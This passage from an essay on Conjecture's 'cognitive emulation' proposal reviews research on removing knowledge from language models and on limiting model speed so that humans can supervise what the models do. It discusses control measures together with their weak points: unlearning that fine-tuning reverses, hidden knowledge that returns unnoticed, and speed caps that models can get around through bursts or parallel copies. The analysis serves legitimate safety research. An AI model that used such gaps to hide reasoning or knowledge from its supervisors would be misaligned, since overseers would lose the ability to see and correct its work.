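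The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the filtered-out biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a poor test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. Their ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing topic.

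The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. They answered questions about a biology paper well when given its summary. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since anyone can give a published model a search tool. For cognitive emulation it's an advantage, because a model that can't recall a subject but can read about it has to get its facts from the prompt, where a supervisor can see them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company could open a database of sensitive facts only to users it trusts.

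Filtering works for a topic that someone can describe in advance. It would be much harder to remove everything a tenancy lawyer doesn't know, and each new set of exclusions requires training another model from scratch.

### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning methods train a finished model further until it stops answering questions on a topic. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal numbers whenever the topic comes up. At first it worked about as well as filtering, and it also stopped the model from using facts in the prompt. But it failed quickly under further training, even on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Earlier safeguards have typically failed within several hundred training steps. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together, withstood further training combined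 with a prompt that contained the answer.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They retaught models some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be worked out from the first set. The models recovered about 88% of their original accuracy on the second set, which should not have happened if unlearning had removed those facts.

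Hidden facts are arguably worse for a CoEm than facts its developers know it has. The developers' records would show that the model knows nothing about a subject, but a later update could bring the knowledge back without anyone noticing.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights more directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how sharply the model's predictions get worse, on average over a large sample of text, when its weights shift in a given direction. Directions that many texts depend on have a steep average. A direction used to recite one passage matters a lot for that passage but hardly at all for the rest, so its average is nearly flat. They removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

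| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still reason logically and almost stopped reciting memorized text, but its arithmetic declined more than its factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. The model reasoned in the same words as before the edit, but added the three numbers and got 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

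The edit stops recitation much better than it removes knowledge. A model that keeps three quarters of its score on factual questions could still know far more than any person.

### Moving facts to an outside store

Another approach stores facts outside the model's weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio. A model needs to learn that people are born on some date and in some place, because this helps with many other sentences, but it could look up Napoleon's date and place of birth.

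Zhao and colleagues had a language model go through Wikipedia and mark each specific fact, such as Napoleon's birth date, as a lookup. The facts went into a database of 54.6 million entries. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to make every next token more likely, but here it skipped the tokens that came from the database, so the model being trained was not directly trained to memorise them. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query, the software inserts the answer into the text, and the model continues.

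One such model, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9% for accuracy on the biographies it wrote. The same model with ordinary training scored 14%, and Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34%. Zhao and colleagues didn't attempt reasoning that chains several facts together.

This comes close to the causal trace that Leahy wanted. The record shows the model's queries and the results, and a supervisor can correct an entry and run the step again. An outside store could also help with the swap test when people's ignorance matters. A court replacing a juror with a CoEm could remove newspaper coverage of the case from the store, which would be far easier than removing it from the weights.

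*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that is more accurate but leaves a less complete record. The model searches with its internal numbers instead of a written query, so people can see which entry it fetched but not what it was looking for. Its larger store has 2.2 billion entries, each a readable phrase with a link to its source. A model with 360 million parameters answered 21.7% of a set of hard factual questions, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. With the store switched off, its score fell to 0.5%, so most of the relevant facts had moved to the store. It still answered 17% of a set of questions about obscure people and things, so some other facts had stayed in the model. With the store on, most of its errors on that set came from fetching the wrong entry.

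DeepSeek's Engram also separates facts from the rest of the model, but stores them in a form people can't read. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses the last two or three tokens to find rows in a huge table of learned numbers. The model then reduces the influence of rows that don't fit the context. An ordinary model needs several layers to recognise a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", while Engram can fetch much of the information needed in one lookup. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model was trained with the table, so switching it off may have disrupted more than recall.

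Engram improved reasoning more than recall. A model with an Engram table scored 55.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9% for a model of the same size without one. On trivia, the scores were 50.7% and 48.8%. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to recognise phrases. The representations in the Engram model's fifth layer resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model. A CoEm's developers might not welcome this, because an Engram table lets a model do more hidden reasoning in each forward pass without extra layers.

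### A small cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has argued for going much further. In June 2025 he described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for ability. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise his name and could look the date up. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, Karpathy suggested that a poor memory helps people by forcing them to look for general patterns, and that models do this less well because of everything they have memorised. He guessed that in 20 years a good core might need only a billion parameters.

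A core would suit cognitive emulation well. Its weights would hold few answers, so Block's worry about machines that look up their answers would matter less, and most of the facts behind a step would have to come from the prompt. Bojie Li's results also give the idea some support, since newer models reason better than older ones of the same size without knowing more.

The experiments so far suggest that models best retain their reasoning ability when the prompt contains the facts. Logic and reading comprehension held up after Merullo and colleagues edited the weights and when Cheng and colleagues switched off the table. Arithmetic held up less well, though a calculator could make up for that. These models were all far less capable than the leading ones, so it's still a guess that a core could reason as well as the leading models do.

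A core still needs enough knowledge to work out what to look up. It can search for William the Conqueror because it retains some trace of the name. A lawyer notices an odd clause because they have read many ordinary ones, and a core that had lost the equivalent experience might never check the statute. It would also be unlikely to connect the unit distance problem with class field theory. Losing such connections would make a CoEm easier to supervise but worse at discovery, which matters because Conjecture hoped to use CoEms for AI safety research.

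Removing facts wouldn't make the remaining reasoning human, either, as the tiny network that added by trigonometry shows.

### Four ways to limit speed

"Slowing down" an AI can mean several different limits, and each leaves a way to do more work.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Slower clock | Tokens that one copy writes in an hour | The size of each step and the number of copies |
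| Fewer tokens per call | Written reasoning and computation in one call | The number of calls and the work done per token |
| Less serial depth | The longest stretch of unreadable reasoning | Recall, parallel computation and the length of the reply |
| Fewer copies | Calls that run at the same time | The speed of each copy |

If developers limited a model to 200 tokens a minute, about the pace of speech, a person could read everything a single copy wrote as it appeared. But the limit needs to apply over a short time window, as AlphaStar's did. With a limit of 12,000 tokens an hour, which is the same average pace, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could use up its allowance in two minutes and then wait 58 minutes.

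Slowing a model down also does little unless developers limit the number of copies. A hundred copies working at the pace of speech would finish the earlier job of 1,000 calls in 100 minutes, but a supervisor would still need 100 hours to read the results. Limiting only the number of copies fails too, because one very fast copy can do years of work in a few days. Developers would have to cap the number of copies multiplied by their speed.

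A cap on tokens per call could make matters worse if it is too tight, because the model would have to leave out premises or do more of its reasoning inside each forward pass, where people can't read it. A model as good at unwritten reasoning as Claude Mythos 5.2 might still perform almost as well. A looser cap of a few thousand tokens seems more useful, because it would make something as large as the Erdős disproof harder to do in a single call, and people could inspect what each call passes to the next.

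A limit on serial depth would rule out models that pass hidden numbers from one token to the next. But it wouldn't stop a model from recalling an idea from a distant field in one pass. Engram's results also suggest that two models of similar depth can fit different amounts of reasoning into that depth.

None of the four limits directly bounds how much human work a step does, because some models do far more with each token than others. Developers would therefore have to time sample steps again for each new model, and tighten the limits if that model did more work within them.

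### Whether limited models can compete

Limiting a model's knowledge can take little computation and can even be profitable. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation in *Deep Ignorance*, and an outside store of facts gave small models the factual accuracy of much larger ones. Companies may want such stores anyway, because they can correct an entry without retraining the model. But developers may also be tempted to add knowledge when storing it takes less computation. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a small model and slowed it by less than 3%.

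Limiting a model's speed is a bigger commercial disadvantage than limiting its knowledge. A customer who can get a job done in four minutes is unlikely to choose a system that deliberately takes 100, unless the slower system is noticeably more trustworthy or the law requires it.

Readers of the February 2023 proposal raised this objection straight away. One said it was unclear why Conjecture thought CoEms would be competitive or why anyone else would adopt them. Another would have liked the project much more if it had started seven years earlier, but thought it now needed "huge miracles" to finish in time. Someone replied that a project that starts late can still catch up, citing a rival project to sequence the human genome that began nearly seven years after the first, used a different technology and finished at about the same time.

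That can happen, but the rival succeeded because its method was faster, and Conjecture called its own method a slower path to human-level AI. The delay also matters more now, because at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer a year behind has models that can handle tasks only about a tenth as long.

Conjecture answered that the slower path would be "much safer". In its July 2023 introduction, it accepted that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence and wrote that "this is the point", because it believed there was no safe way to scale autonomous black-box systems that far. If that belief is right, comparing the two approaches on capability is a mistake, because a rival that reached superintelligence first would gain nothing from a system it couldn't control.

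This is a good reason for a careful developer to choose the slower path, but it doesn't stop a careless one from taking the faster path and endangering everyone. Conjecture hoped people would use CoEms to solve the hardest safety problems before anyone deployed the first artificial general intelligence, so the slower path could fail by taking too long, even if it were perfectly safe.

One commenter asked whether the plan for getting CoEms adopted was to persuade lawmakers to ban the alternatives. Conjecture's proposal doesn't include such a plan, but a ban may be the only way to make strict speed limits last. A company can move facts from its models to an external store without its competitors doing the same, and may get a better product. But if it slows its models to the pace of speech, it needs its competitors to slow theirs too.
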